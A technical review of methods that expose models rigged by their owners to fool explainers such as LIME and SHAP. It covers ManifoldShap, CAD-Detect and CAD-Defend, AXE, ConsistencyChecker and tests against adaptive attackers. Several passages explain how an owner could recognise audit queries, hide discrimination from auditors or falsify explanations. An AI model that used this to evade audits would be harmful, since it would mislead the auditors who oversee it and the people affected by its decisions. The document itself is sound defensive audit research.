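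Frye and colleagues' claim holds for exact conditional Shapley values. If two models give the same output for every input that can occur, these values are the same for both, so a scaffolded classifier can't change them through its outputs on impossible hybrids. Estimates of the values may be less resistant to this manipulation, and a high conditional value for a sensitive feature doesn't prove that the model uses it.

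### The joint baseline

Yeh and colleagues propose a value function that does meet their definition:

$$v_J(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S}).$$

Here $x'$ is a fixed baseline, such as the average record, and $p$ is the data density, so the model's answer to an impossible hybrid is multiplied by zero. Robustness with $T=1$ follows because changing the model changes $v_J(S)$ by exactly the weighted amount that the definition of robustness limits to $\epsilon$. They also prove that this is the only value function that satisfies seven axioms, which adapt properties such as linearity and symmetry to account for the density.

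The method needs a density estimate, which Yeh and colleagues obtain from a classifier that separates real records from artificial ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability $c$ of being real, the estimated density is proportional to $c/(1-c)$. In an image experiment, training this classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate. In the census attack, the joint-baseline score for sex fell only slightly.

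Taufiq and colleagues object that the method explains $f\cdot p$, the model multiplied by the data density, instead of the model itself. In their example, the two features are independent and normally distributed, and the model is $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$ and leaves a function of $x_2$. A version of the joint baseline that averages over many baselines then ranks $x_2$ first in every case, although the model doesn't use it. This is a serious objection for an auditor, because a feature can get a high score just by affecting how common a record is.

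### ManifoldShap

Taufiq and colleagues use the data manifold only to decide which inputs count. Their method, ManifoldShap, fixes a region $Z$ of realistic inputs and defines

$$v_Z(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z\bigr].$$

The notation $do(X_S=x_S)$ means setting the known features by intervention, as opposed to observing them. In the simplest causal setting, which they use in their tests on real data, this amounts to making ordinary SHAP hybrids and discarding those outside $Z$. If $h_l$ is the hybrid made with the $l$-th background record, and a classifier $g$ returns 1 for inputs in $Z$ and 0 for others, the estimate is

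$$v_Z(S)\approx\frac{\sum_l g(h_l)\,f(h_l)}{\sum_l g(h_l)}.$$

Neighbourhood SHAP, by contrast, weights hybrids by their distance from the case, whether or not they are realistic.

There are two standard ways to choose $Z$. The density manifold contains every input whose density exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The mass manifold sets $\epsilon$ to give the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the data, such as 99.9%. Both require a density estimate, which gets harder as the number of features grows. With kernel density estimation, a standard method that places a small bump on each record, halving the error takes about 11 times as much data with 10 features and over 11,000 times as much with 50. For tables with many features, Taufiq and colleagues suggest a variational autoencoder. An auditor can also train a classifier to recognize hybrids directly, as the attacker does.

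If two models differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere in $Z$, their value functions also differ by at most $\delta$, because $v_Z$ is an average over points in $Z$. Changes to a model outside $Z$ have no effect. With the density manifold, ManifoldShap also meets the definition of robustness by Yeh and colleagues, with $T=1/\epsilon$. It can do so because it explains only cases inside $Z$, where the density exceeds $\epsilon$. Taufiq and colleagues prove that among value functions that average the model's outputs and ignore changes outside $Z$, theirs is as close as possible to the interventional one.

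ManifoldShap keeps linearity and a form of local accuracy, in which the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over $Z$. Features that are interchangeable in the model get equal scores only if swapping them also leaves the density and $Z$ unchanged. The most important property lost is the guarantee that a feature the model ignores scores zero. Taufiq and colleagues prove that guarantee only when $Z$ is a box, where each feature has its own permitted range regardless of the others. But in a box, mixing features from two realistic records always gives another realistic record, so the defense would be unnecessary.

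They measured this loss in a simulation with two features whose correlation was 0.85. The honest model used only feature 1. The manipulated one was identical within the 99.9% mass manifold but added five times feature 2 outside it. The table gives the share of 500 cases in which feature 2 wrongly scored higher.

| Value function | Honest model | Manipulated model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | over 50% |
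| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| Conditional | over 30% | more than ManifoldShap |
| Joint baseline, averaged | about 20% | more than ManifoldShap |

In a similar test with 100 to 500 features, all with a correlation of 0.9, ManifoldShap ranked the right feature first in over 80% of cases. Interventional values did so in fewer than 10%, and conditional values in fewer than half.

Taufiq and colleagues also recreated the attack on the COMPAS and Communities and Crime datasets, using two decoy features that were imperfect copies of the sensitive feature. Interventional, conditional and joint-baseline Shapley values all ranked a decoy first more often than they ranked the sensitive feature first. ManifoldShap ranked the sensitive feature first in most cases and never ranked a decoy first.

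This test was easier than a real audit would be. The scaffolded classifier switched models at the boundary of $Z$, and ManifoldShap used the same $Z$, so the defender knew exactly where the deception began. An auditor would have to estimate the boundary separately, and wherever the auditor's region extended beyond the model owner's, the harmless model's answers would enter the explanation.

The decoys' scores also point to a flaw in the classifier. On COMPAS, each decoy was 1 for about 90% of African American defendants and 0 for everyone else, so a defendant of another race with a decoy of 1 can't exist. A perfect classifier would discard every such hybrid. Fixing a decoy at 1 would then leave only African American defendants, so the decoy would receive part of the credit for race, and the explanation would be less clear-cut. Yet Taufiq and colleagues report scores of zero for the decoys,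 which is possible only if the classifier accepted impossible hybrids.

As features become more strongly related, ManifoldShap loses its advantage over conditional values. In another simulation, the two methods gave similar scores once the correlation reached 0.99. For the applicant in the race and postcode data, $Z$ contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), and ManifoldShap gives race and postcode 0.25 each, whether the model uses race or postcode.

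## Can an auditor detect a scaffolded classifier from its answers?

Even a correct explanation doesn't show whether the owner tried to falsify it, but the model's answers may reveal an attempt. Suppose the model labels a perturbed sample low-risk but labels the 15 real defendants who closely resemble it high-risk. One such case may be a quirk of the model, but thousands suggest that it uses a different rule for perturbed samples.

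Carmichael and Scheirer built a test on this idea. It needs only the model's final decisions and reference data, meaning realistic records the auditor holds independently of the model's owner. Their scoring method, KNN-CAD, rates how well each decision fits the decisions for similar real records. CAD-Detect uses the scores to decide whether the model is deceptive, and CAD-Defend uses them to repair the explanation.

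### Scoring an answer against its neighbors

Formally, an output $y$ is a conditional anomaly for an input $x$ if its probability satisfies

$$P(y\mid x)<\tau$$

for some low threshold $\tau$. Ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for strange inputs, would be useless here, because an explainer sends strange inputs to honest models too. Several methods for finding conditional anomalies already existed, but Carmichael and Scheirer considered those based on deep learning too data-hungry, and most of the others poor at handling categories such as gender or type of offense.

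KNN-CAD, short for k-nearest neighbors conditional anomaly detector, estimates the probability from nearby real records. The auditor first sends the reference data to the model and stores its answers. To score the answer to a new input, KNN-CAD finds the $k$ nearest reference records and sorts their distances into two groups, one for neighbors that received the same answer and one for neighbors that received the other. It reduces each group to a single distance, $d_{\text{own}}$ or $d_{\text{other}}$, and passes the logarithm of their ratio through the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

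$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-\log(d_{\text{other}}/d_{\text{own}})\bigr)}=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{own}}}.$$

A low score marks an anomaly. If $d_{\text{own}}=4$ and $d_{\text{other}}=1$, the records with the other answer are much closer, and the score is $1/(1+4)=0.2$. An empty group counts as infinitely far away, so the score is 1 when all the neighbors share the answer and 0 when none do.

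In the main experiments, $k$ was 15 and each group's distance was that of its farthest member, so the score can contradict a majority vote. If 14 neighbors share the answer, the farthest at distance 4, and a single dissenter lies at distance 1, the score is 0.2. If 14 neighbors dissent, the farthest at distance 4, and the only one that agrees lies at distance 1, the score is 0.8. Using the mean, median or smallest distance would change the scores in such cases, but on Communities and Crime all four choices separated honest from deceptive models about equally well, with the smallest distance slightly ahead.

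### From single scores to a verdict

CAD-Detect compares the scores of real and perturbed inputs in five steps:

1. It splits the reference data, using 90% as neighbors and keeping 10% for testing.
2. It scores the model's answers to the test records.
3. It has LIME or SHAP generate perturbed samples around those records and scores the answers to them.
4. For each set of scores, it draws the cumulative curve, which gives the share of scores at or below each value, and measures the area under it.
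5. It subtracts the area for the real records from the area for the perturbed samples and raises the alarm if the difference reaches a threshold.

Despite the curves, the result depends only on two averages. For scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ between 0 and 1, each score adds to the cumulative curve from $s_i$ up to 1, so

$$\int_0^1 F(s)\,ds=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(1-s_i)=1-\bar s,$$

where $F$ is the cumulative curve and $\bar s$ the mean score. The difference between the two areas is therefore

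$$\Delta=(1-\bar s_{\text{perturbed}})-(1-\bar s_{\text{real}})=\bar s_{\text{real}}-\bar s_{\text{perturbed}}.$$

An auditor can compute $\Delta$ without the curves by subtracting the mean scores. If answers to real records average 0.9 and answers to perturbed samples average 0.6, $\Delta$ is 0.3. But $\Delta$ doesn't detect a change in the spread of the scores that leaves their mean the same, for example if slightly higher scores elsewhere offset a small group of very low ones.

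An auditor has to average over many samples because single scores are unreliable. When the decoy is a coin flip, half of the harmless answers match the biased rule by chance, and even a perfect comparison with neighbors would find nothing odd about them. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well each sample's score predicted whether the model had treated that sample as real, with 1 for a perfect match. Under attack, the results ranged from 0.61 to 0.81, while giving every input a score of 0.5 would have produced 0.75.

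### Results with SHAP and LIME

Carmichael and Scheirer compared an honest model with scaffolded classifiers that used one or two decoys, for each explainer on each of the three usual datasets. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of $\Delta$ over ten runs.

| Explainer | Dataset | Honest model | One decoy | Two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | COMPAS | −0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.01 |
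| SHAP | German Credit | −0.05 ± 0.00 | 0.12 ± 0.01 | not tested |
| SHAP | Communities and Crime | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.13 ± 0.01 | 0.12 ± 0.01 |
| LIME | COMPAS | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.30 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| LIME | German Credit | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.18 ± 0.02 | not tested |
| LIME | Communities and Crime | 0.09 ± 0.01 | 0.12 ± 0.01 | 0.12 ± 0.01 |

They report that the method detects every attack without false alarms if the threshold is between 0.00 and 0.12 for SHAP and between 0.11 and 0.12 for LIME. With SHAP, honest models score from −0.05 to 0.00 and attacked models from 0.12 to 0.25, so a threshold of 0.06 is about six standard deviations from the nearest model on either side.

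The LIME result is much weaker. The honest models average 0.07 to 0.11 and the attacked ones 0.12 to 0.30, a gap of 0.01, while scores vary by 0.01 to 0.02 between runs. If scores are normally distributed across runs, a threshold of 0.115 would wrongly flag the honest COMPAS model in about 31% of runs and miss each deceptive Communities and Crime model equally often. This estimate is rough because the means are rounded, but "without false positives" is true only of the averages.

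The thresholds also come from the same three datasets used to judge the method. One check is to use the table's scores to set a threshold midway between the highest honest score and the lowest attacked score on two datasets, then apply it to the third. With SHAP, this classifies every model correctly, whichever dataset is left out. With LIME, leaving out Communities and Crime gives a threshold of 0.145, which misses both deceptive models on that dataset. Leaving out COMPAS gives a threshold of 0.105, which flags the honest COMPAS model.

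Even these standard deviations may understate the uncertainty. They reflect variation from the explainer's random sampling, the random decoys and the retraining of the query detector, but apparently not from the choice of reference records. If Carmichael and Scheirer kept the original split, the German Credit reference data had 100 applicants, 10 of them test records. Choosing a different 10 test records could have moved the mean score of the real records by more than 0.02.

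SHAP is harder to attack than LIME because its samples stay closer to real records. This also makes SHAP easier to defend, since KNN-CAD can find real neighbors whose answers are informative. On Communities and Crime, which has 100 features, a LIME sample may have no close neighbors.

### What counted as an honest model

Carmichael and Scheirer measured false alarms on runs without an attack, in which they replaced the query detector with a dummy that treated every input as real. The "honest" models in these runs were therefore the biased models themselves, honest only in that they discriminated openly.

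This is a fair control for the effect of switching rules, since only the switching differs. But it measures false alarms on only three models, each of which follows a rule on a single feature. An ordinary credit model weighs many features and may behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data, and the experiments don't show what $\Delta$ it would have.

An honest model can receive low scores. Suppose every real house costs 3,000 euros per square meter, and an honest model outputs 1 for houses over 200 square meters and 0 for the rest, whatever their price. An explainer sends the model a hybrid of 300 square meters for 150,000 euros. The distance between two houses is the sum of their differences in size and price, as in the KNN-CAD experiments, with size in units of 100 square meters and price in units of 300,000 euros. Every real house between 50 and 300 square meters is then 2.5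 units from the hybrid. Because the neighbors that received a 1 are as far away as those that received a 0, the model's correct answer scores only 0.5. The model's answer for a real house of 300 square meters scores 1, because all its close neighbors are large houses.

A deceptive model that classified the hybrid by its price would output 0 and also score 0.5. The hybrid is as close to small houses as to large ones, so the reference data can't show which output is normal. The test needs perturbed samples that are artificial enough for the query detector to recognize but realistic enough to have informative neighbors. SHAP's samples apparently meet both conditions more often than LIME's. Carmichael and Scheirer likewise interpret a higher $\Delta$ for an honest model as a sign that more of the explainer's samples lie off the data manifold.

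An alarm also doesn't prove discrimination. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that an owner might answer artificial queries differently to protect private data, or to stop competitors from copying the model through its outputs. Even then, the auditor would know not to trust the explanation. Carmichael and Scheirer assume that the owner deceives consistently, and acknowledge that occasional deception is harder to detect.

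### CAD-Defend

CAD-Defend repairs an explanation by discarding suspicious samples. It perturbs a case as usual, scores the model's answers, drops every sample that scores below a threshold, and draws replacements until it has enough. LIME or SHAP then fits its linear model to the remaining samples. If too few pass, the auditor can limit the number of rounds or lower the threshold.

The threshold in the experiments was 0.75. A sample with mixed neighbors passes only if its farthest disagreeing neighbor is more than three times as far away as its farthest agreeing one. Most samples that pass probably have 15 neighbors that all agree. The threshold could therefore remove useful evidence about an honest model, because neighbors are mixed near the model's decision boundary, where small changes to an input reverse the decision.

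Carmichael and Scheirer measured the repair by correlating each explanation's ranking of features with the features the model used on real records. The correlation stays well below 1 even for good explanations, because only one feature matters and the order of the others is arbitrary.

| Dataset and attack | LIME, honest model | LIME, attacked | LIME, attacked, with CAD-Defend | SHAP, honest model | SHAP, attacked | SHAP, attacked, with CAD-Defend |
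|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, one decoy | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| COMPAS, two decoys | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| German Credit, one decoy | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Communities and Crime, one decoy | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Communities and Crime, two decoys | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

CAD-Defend improved the correlation in every attack, usually to about the level of the honest model. On Communities and Crime with two decoys, the repaired explanations scored higher than ordinary explanations of the honest model, so the measure doesn't depend only on whether an explanation finds the sensitive feature. In the rankings, the repair partly failed for LIME with one decoy on Communities and Crime, where CAD-Defend raised the white share of the population to second place more often, but not to first.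 Carmichael and Scheirer consider the other repairs successful.

They don't explain the failure, but the filter itself may be responsible. Take a scaffolded classifier on COMPAS with one decoy, and suppose that the detector catches every perturbed sample and that each sample's neighbors share its race. There are then four kinds of samples:

| Race | Decoy | Answer to the sample | Answer to its neighbors | Result |
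|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | kept |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | discarded |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | discarded |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | kept |

The filter keeps only samples in which race and the decoy agree. The two features are identical on these samples, so fitting a linear model cannot show which one determines the answer. Harmless answers pass the filter only when they happen to match the biased rule, and they support the decoy as much as they support race.

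With two decoys, the unbiased model outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Among the remaining samples, neither decoy is correlated with race by itself, so a linear model attributes the output to race. On COMPAS with LIME, the average squared difference between the repaired explanations and the honest model's was 0.05 with one decoy and 0.00 with two.

The same reasoning fits the other datasets. On Communities and Crime, the sensitive feature is a percentage that the biased model compares with the average, while the decoy is 0 or 1. After filtering, a linear model can reproduce the answers exactly from the decoy but only roughly from the percentage, so the decoy ranks higher in the explanation. On German Credit, gender has two values and the decoy is a numerical loan rate, so a linear model can fit the answers better from gender, and the repair worked.

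If this account is right, CAD-Defend's success depends partly on the form of the decoy. An auditor should be suspicious if a sensitive feature and an apparently irrelevant one are tied at the top of a repaired explanation. CAD-Detect avoids the problem because it counts the answers that don't fit their neighbors, which CAD-Defend discards.

### How much data the test needs

KNN-CAD was nearly as accurate on COMPAS when it drew neighbors from 10% of the data as when it drew them from most of it. If the original split applied, that 10% is only about 60 defendants, and the 15 nearest neighbors make up a quarter of them. Such a coarse comparison can work because the biased rule depends on a single feature that divides defendants almost evenly. A model that combined many features would probably need a denser set of neighbors.

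CAD-Detect also needs far fewer perturbed samples than a full set of explanations, so an auditor can run it before generating any. On COMPAS, the gap between honest and deceptive models became stable after about 1,000 samples, while explaining every test record would take millions.

### Comparing outputs without looking at inputs

A similar problem arises in network intrusion detection systems, which classify traffic as normal or malicious. *Deceiving Post-hoc Explainable AI (XAI) Methods in Network Intrusion Detection*, by Senevirathna, Siniarski and colleagues, describes a malicious developer who adds a hidden rule to such a system and uses scaffolding to conceal it from auditors. The rule might, for example, restrict a competitor's service. In the paper's demonstration, much of the importance of the feature that records the type of network service shifted to an unrelated feature.

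Their detector is simpler than CAD-Detect. The auditor sends real data and perturbed data separately and measures the distance between the two distributions of outputs. The poster calls the measure "Halligan distance", probably a misprint for the Hellinger distance, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the possible outputs $y$ is

$$H(p,q)=\sqrt{1-\sum_y\sqrt{p(y)\,q(y)}}.$$

The distance is 0 if both kinds of input produce each output equally often and 1 if they never produce the same output. It varied with the size of the perturbations, and Senevirathna and colleagues left choosing a threshold to future work. The full paper, published in 2024 under almost the same title, tested the attack and the detector on NSL-KDD, a standard intrusion dataset, and simulated the attack on data from a 5G network. According to its abstract, the detector identifies an affected model "with extremely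 high confidence".

A detector of this kind ignores which input produced which output, so it can miss a deceptive model and flag an honest one. The biased COMPAS model labels 51.4% of real defendants high-risk. If the unbiased decoy is a coin flip, it labels 50% of the perturbed samples high-risk. The Hellinger distance between those rates is only 0.01, even though the two rules are completely different. An honest model might output 1 only for houses that are both large and expensive. If half of real houses are large, and the same half are expensive, it outputs 1 for 50% of them. An explainer that varies size and price independently lowers this to 25%, which gives a distance of 0.18, far larger than the deceptive model's.

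The comparison may work well in intrusion detection if the hidden rule and the accurate classifier flag very different amounts of traffic. With lending and sentencing data, an owner can easily choose a harmless rule that has the same approval rate, so it is much safer to compare each answer with those of its neighbors.

### Checking explanations on real records

AXE, the score that Rawal and colleagues compute from real records alone, also relies on nearest neighbors. For each case, it takes the features the explanation ranks highest, finds the nearest records on only those features, and predicts the model's output from its outputs for those records. The score is the share of correct predictions.

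On the ten scaffolded classifiers, explanations scored 0.96 to 1.00 when they named the sensitive feature, 0.68 to 0.77 when they named a decoy, and 0.53 to 0.79 when they named some other feature. On every classifier, the sensitive feature scored at least 0.17 higher than any other feature. An auditor could use this gap to detect when LIME's explanation is wrong. If LIME names an irrelevant column that scores 0.74, while race scores 0.99, its explanation doesn't describe how the model treats real people.

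Some of these scores look too high. On COMPAS, the decoys scored between 0.73 and 0.76, but they should predict the outputs no better than a coin toss, because they are unrelated to race and about half of the defendants belong to each group. The scores are probably too high because AXE includes the case being predicted among the records it predicts from, so an auditor should leave that case out.

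Rawal and colleagues report that AXE detects the manipulation with a 100% success rate. All ten models in the test were deceptive, though, so it couldn't measure false alarms. False alarms could be common where features are strongly related. If race and postcode always agree, for example, AXE gives both a score of 1 even when the model uses only postcode. AXE shows which features predict the model's decisions, which is weaker evidence than showing which features the model uses.

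### Detection with and without labeled examples

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2022), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, studied a case where the model's owner supplies the explanations and can falsify them. They used neural networks that classified movie reviews as positive or negative and scientific abstracts by field. The truthful explanations came from GradCAM, which uses a network's internal gradients to score each word. They created deceptive explanations by setting the scores of chosen words to zero, or by multiplying each score by a random factor between $1-k$ and $1+k$. In other tests, they paired a false decision with an explanation that supported it.

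Some lies are provably undetectable without knowledge of the subject. Someone who had never seen a cat or a dog could not catch a model that always swapped the two labels and explained each answer accordingly. But if a model's owner falsely denies using a feature, an auditor can expose the lie by finding two inputs that differ only in that feature and receive different decisions. Such pairs may not exist in a given dataset, and checking every possible input would take too long.

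Researchers trained a neural network to detect deception from the text, the decision and the explanation, using labeled examples of truthful and deceptive cases. Its accuracy rarely exceeded 60% for very slight deception, where guessing would give 50%, but rose above 90% for stronger deception. People did worse in a study with 140 usable participants. Their average agreement that a classification was correct was 3.74 out of 5 for true decisions and 3.58 for false ones. The difference was statistically significant but too small to help any individual reader.

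An auditor rarely has labeled examples of deception, so Schneider and colleagues also tested two methods that don't need them. The better one, ConsistencyChecker, trains 35 networks of varying size to imitate the decisions of the model being audited. It generates a truthful explanation from each network, averages these explanations, and measures how far each one is from the average. The owner's explanations are probably false if they are much further from the average than the networks' explanations are. The other method checks whether a classifier can recover the decisions from the explanations, and it was less sensitive to omitted words.

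ConsistencyChecker works only if the deception is larger than the natural disagreement among honest networks. Multiplying a word's true score $a$ by the random factor adds $a^2k^2/3$ to its expected squared distance from the average. At $k=0.8$, where the unsupervised methods reliably detected this kind of distortion, that is about 21% of the squared score. Removing a word is easier to notice, especially if the word is important. Leaving out one word with a score of $2m$ adds about $4m^2$ to the total, about twice as much as leaving out two words with a score of $m$ each. Detection also improved when the imitations had the same architecture and differed only in their training data, so it helps the auditor to know what kind of model the owner uses.

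Schneider and colleagues did not test ConsistencyChecker on a scaffolded classifier, but an auditor could adapt it. The auditor would train the imitations on the model's answers to real records, which follow the biased rule, and then use LIME to explain both the imitations and the model. If LIME attributed the imitations' answers to race and the model's to a decoy, the discrepancy would expose the deception. If race and postcode always matched in the data, some imitations would use race and others postcode, and the auditor would see that the data couldn't show which one the model used.

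The imitations could also make CAD-Detect more reliable with LIME. Its weakness is that it uses one threshold for every dataset, even though honest models score 0.07 on German Credit and 0.11 on COMPAS. Within each dataset, the deceptive models score 0.03 to 0.19 higher than the honest one, a gap at least three times the larger standard deviation between runs. An auditor could run CAD-Detect on several imitations, which are honest by construction, and use their scores as the baseline for the model being audited.

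## Do the defenses hold against an attacker who knows them?

Most experiments on these defenses test them against an older attack, in which the model's owner trains the query detector on ordinary LIME or SHAP samples. The auditor then uses different samples. But a real owner can read the papers on these defenses, and several of the defenses have public code. An owner who knows which defense the auditor is using and designs the model accordingly is an adaptive attacker.

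### The lesson from adversarial examples

Researchers studying adversarial examples faced this problem earlier. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, with a small change that makes a model misclassify it. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) showed that a slightly modified attack could defeat a defense that had stopped the original. The original attack had failed for superficial reasons, so the paper urges designers to find out why an attack fails before they trust a defense.

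*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is completely specified and limited only by the threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do. If the defenders then change their method, they need a new attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) states that "defending against non-adaptive attacks is necessary but not sufficient."

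Even adaptive tests often miss attacks that would succeed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defenses from leading conferences, although the designers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and have to be tailored to each defense.

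*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and counting, for each image, only the most successful one. That suits an attacker who can use a different attack on every image, but a lender has to deploy one model for all applicants, so defenses against a lender should be judged by their results against the single most successful attacker. In the COMPAS tests by Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, gSHAP with the whole-dataset tree ensemble exposed the original attack far more often than unmodified SHAP did. Against the most successful attacker for each method, the exposure rates are 20% for gSHAP and 25% for unmodified SHAP, so the advantage disappears.

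### What the owner might know

Four kinds of knowledge could help the owner:

- **The explainer:** whether the auditor uses LIME or SHAP, and roughly with which settings. The original attack assumes this much.
- **The type of defense:** for example, that the samples come from a tree ensemble. The owner can then train a similar one.
- **The trained components:** the auditor's actual generator or density estimate, with its thresholds.
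- **The reference data:** the records that the auditor treats as realistic.

In Carmichael and Scheirer's scenario, the owner doesn't know the explainer. In their experiments, however, they trained each query detector on samples from the same explainer that the auditor later used. Their attacker therefore knew more about the explainer than the scenario allows, but nothing about the defense.

Keeping the explainer secret may not help much. Detectors that Saito and colleagues trained on CTGAN output also fooled ordinary LIME, which never ranked the sensitive feature first on any of the three datasets. By contrast, detectors that Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja trained on autoencoder output missed LIME's noise almost completely. But an auditor can't know in advance which kind of detector the owner has.

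Keeping the trained generator secret may not help much either. In the study by Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, attackers removed gSHAP's advantage by fitting their own generators, although it helped them that they could use the same records the explainer's generator was trained on.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend that the law give inspectors access to a model's training data. If an auditor used only that data as a reference, the model's owner would already know the reference data. Carmichael and Scheirer instead assume that the auditor collects reference data separately and that it is very unlikely to overlap with the training data. The owner's knowledge of the reference data matters most for CAD-Detect, which evaluates every answer by its neighbors in that data.

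### Who was tested against what

The table gives the strongest attacker that each defense has faced in the experiments discussed so far.

| Defense | Strongest attacker tested | What the attacker knew about the defense |
|---|---|---|
| CTGAN-LIME | Detector trained on the explainer's own generator | The trained generator, but apparently not the discriminator |
| gLIME, gSHAP, gIME | Detector trained on the same type of generator, at several thresholds on COMPAS | The type of generator and its training data |
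| Knockoffs | Detector trained on knockoff hybrids | The type of defense |
| Neighbourhood SHAP | Detector trained on local hybrids; for the explanations, a copy of the original attack | The sampling method, in the detection test only |
| EMaP | Detector trained with the explainer's settings; no test of explanations | All settings |
| Conditional Shapley values | Network retrained where data are sparse; tampered surrogate | The type of defense, with access to the surrogate |
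| Joint baseline | The same retrained network | Nothing specific to this defense |
| ManifoldShap | Classifier that switched models at the edge of the auditor's region | The exact region, which made the test easier for the defender |
| CLIME | Original attack | Nothing |
| SHLIME | Detectors trained against LIME or SHAP, not the combination | Nothing |
| CAD-Detect, CAD-Defend | Original attack | Nothing |
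| Comparison of output distributions | Ordinary scaffolding | Nothing |
| AXE | Original attack | Nothing |
| ConsistencyChecker | Falsified explanations of varying strength; no scaffolded classifier | Nothing |

Only CTGAN-LIME, the three methods of Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, knockoffs and conditional values have had their explanations tested against an attacker who prepared for them. For Neighbourhood SHAP and EMaP, the adaptive part of the test measured only detection, so it is unknown how the detector's remaining successes would have affected the scores.

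The adaptive tests of sampling methods also all use the same attack, in which the attacker trains a standard classifier on the defense's samples and uses it as the query detector. This is a sensible minimum, but the thirteen failures that Tramèr and colleagues documented show the risk of relying on any single attack. This kind of detector also judges each input separately.

Baniecki and Biecek's survey pairs each defense with the attacks it might address. Of the LIME and SHAP defenses in the table, all those in the survey are paired only with the original scaffolding attack. Baniecki and Biecek found no clear defense against poisoned data or backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular input pattern triggers).

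### When the owner can link queries

Small differences between queries and real inputs add up. Let $D$ again be the total variation distance between one query and one real input, and $D_n$ the distance between a batch of $n$ independent queries and a batch of $n$ real inputs. Then

$$D_n\;\le\;1-(1-D)^n\;\le\;nD.$$

The bound protects the auditor only while $nD$ is small. $D$ would have to be under 0.00004 to guarantee that $D_n$ stays below 0.2 over LIME's usual 5,000 queries. COMPAS has 6,172 records, which is too few for an auditor to measure a distance that small.

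How soon an owner could recognize a batch also depends on how its records differ from real ones. Suppose two generators both have $D=0.01$. In the first, 1% of the records are impossible, such as a community whose population shares add up to more than one, and the rest are perfect. A batch of 300 queries has a 95% chance of including at least one impossible record. The second generator makes 51% of its applicants men when the true share is 50%, and is otherwise perfect. The owner would need about 27,000 queries to notice this with an error rate of 5%. An auditor with limited time should therefore remove impossible records before correcting slightly wrong frequencies.

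The bound assumes independent queries, but an explainer's queries are not independent. Every Kernel SHAP hybrid keeps some of the exact values of the case being explained. Thousands of records with the same age, number of offenses and days in jail would stand out in a log even if each looked real.

Carmichael and Scheirer discuss this risk in an appendix. An owner who noticed that consecutive queries came from one neighborhood could give unbiased answers to all of them. They propose mixing the queries so that consecutive ones concern different cases. They did not test this, but CAD-Detect needs only about 1,000 perturbed samples on COMPAS. Spread over some 60 test defendants, that is about 16 queries per neighborhood, whereas a LIME explanation needs thousands from a single one. An auditor can therefore hide a test for deception more easily than a full set of explanations.

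Mixing changes only the order, though. An owner who keeps a log can sort it again, and the total number of queries, which the bound depends on, stays the same. Carmichael and Scheirer also advise auditors to limit the rate of their queries, which spreads them out among real applications. This makes differences in frequency harder to detect. If queries make up a tenth of the traffic, the 51% in the example becomes 50.1%, and the owner needs about 270,000 queries instead of 27,000 to notice the difference. It doesn't help against impossible records, which are just as easy to spot among real applications.

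The owner also gains less from recognizing that an audit is under way than from recognizing each query. By then, the auditor already has the model's answers to the early queries. If the queries are mixed with real applications, an owner who switches the whole model to its unbiased half also gives real applicants unbiased decisions for as long as the audit lasts.

### When the model deceives only occasionally

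CAD-Detect can miss a model that deceives only occasionally. The detector's score is an average over all cases, so it should rise in proportion to the share of cases in which the model deceives. In Carmichael and Scheirer's tests with SHAP on COMPAS, the score rose from −0.02 without deception to 0.20 with constant deception. An alarm set at 0.06 would therefore usually miss a model that deceived in fewer than about 36% of cases.

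The same model would leave at least 64% of its explanations truthful. About 395 of the 617 test defendants' explanations would rank race first, and an auditor who tabulated them would almost certainly notice the pattern. More generally, if a model deceives in a share $r$ of cases, chosen at random, the chance that all of $m$ explanations are false is $r^m$. Even if the model deceives in 90% of cases, an auditor who reads 29 explanations has a 95% chance of seeing at least one true one.

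The two kinds of evidence are therefore complementary, because frequent deception shows up in the anomaly scores and rare deception leaves the explanations mostly correct. The protection is weaker when an owner can choose which cases to falsify. For example, if an auditor always examined complaints from rejected applicants, the owner could deceive only in those cases, so the auditor should draw cases at random.

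A model can also deceive on only some of the queries for each case. The sensitive feature might then rank lower in every case, but it would keep a substantial part of its score.

### What concealment costs the owner

The limit on detectors also caps how much an owner can discriminate while hiding it. If the detector catches a share $c$ of the queries, then

$$\text{share of real applicants who get the biased decision}\;\le\;1-c+D.$$

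The table applies this to LIME with complete synthetic records and one decoy, assuming the detector catches a random share of the queries. By the linearity argument, race's coefficient then shrinks in proportion to that share.

| Distance $D$ | Half caught: race loses first place | 80% caught: race keeps a fifth of its coefficient | 95% caught: race keeps a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 (ordinary LIME) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
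| 0.5 | 100% | 70% | 55% |
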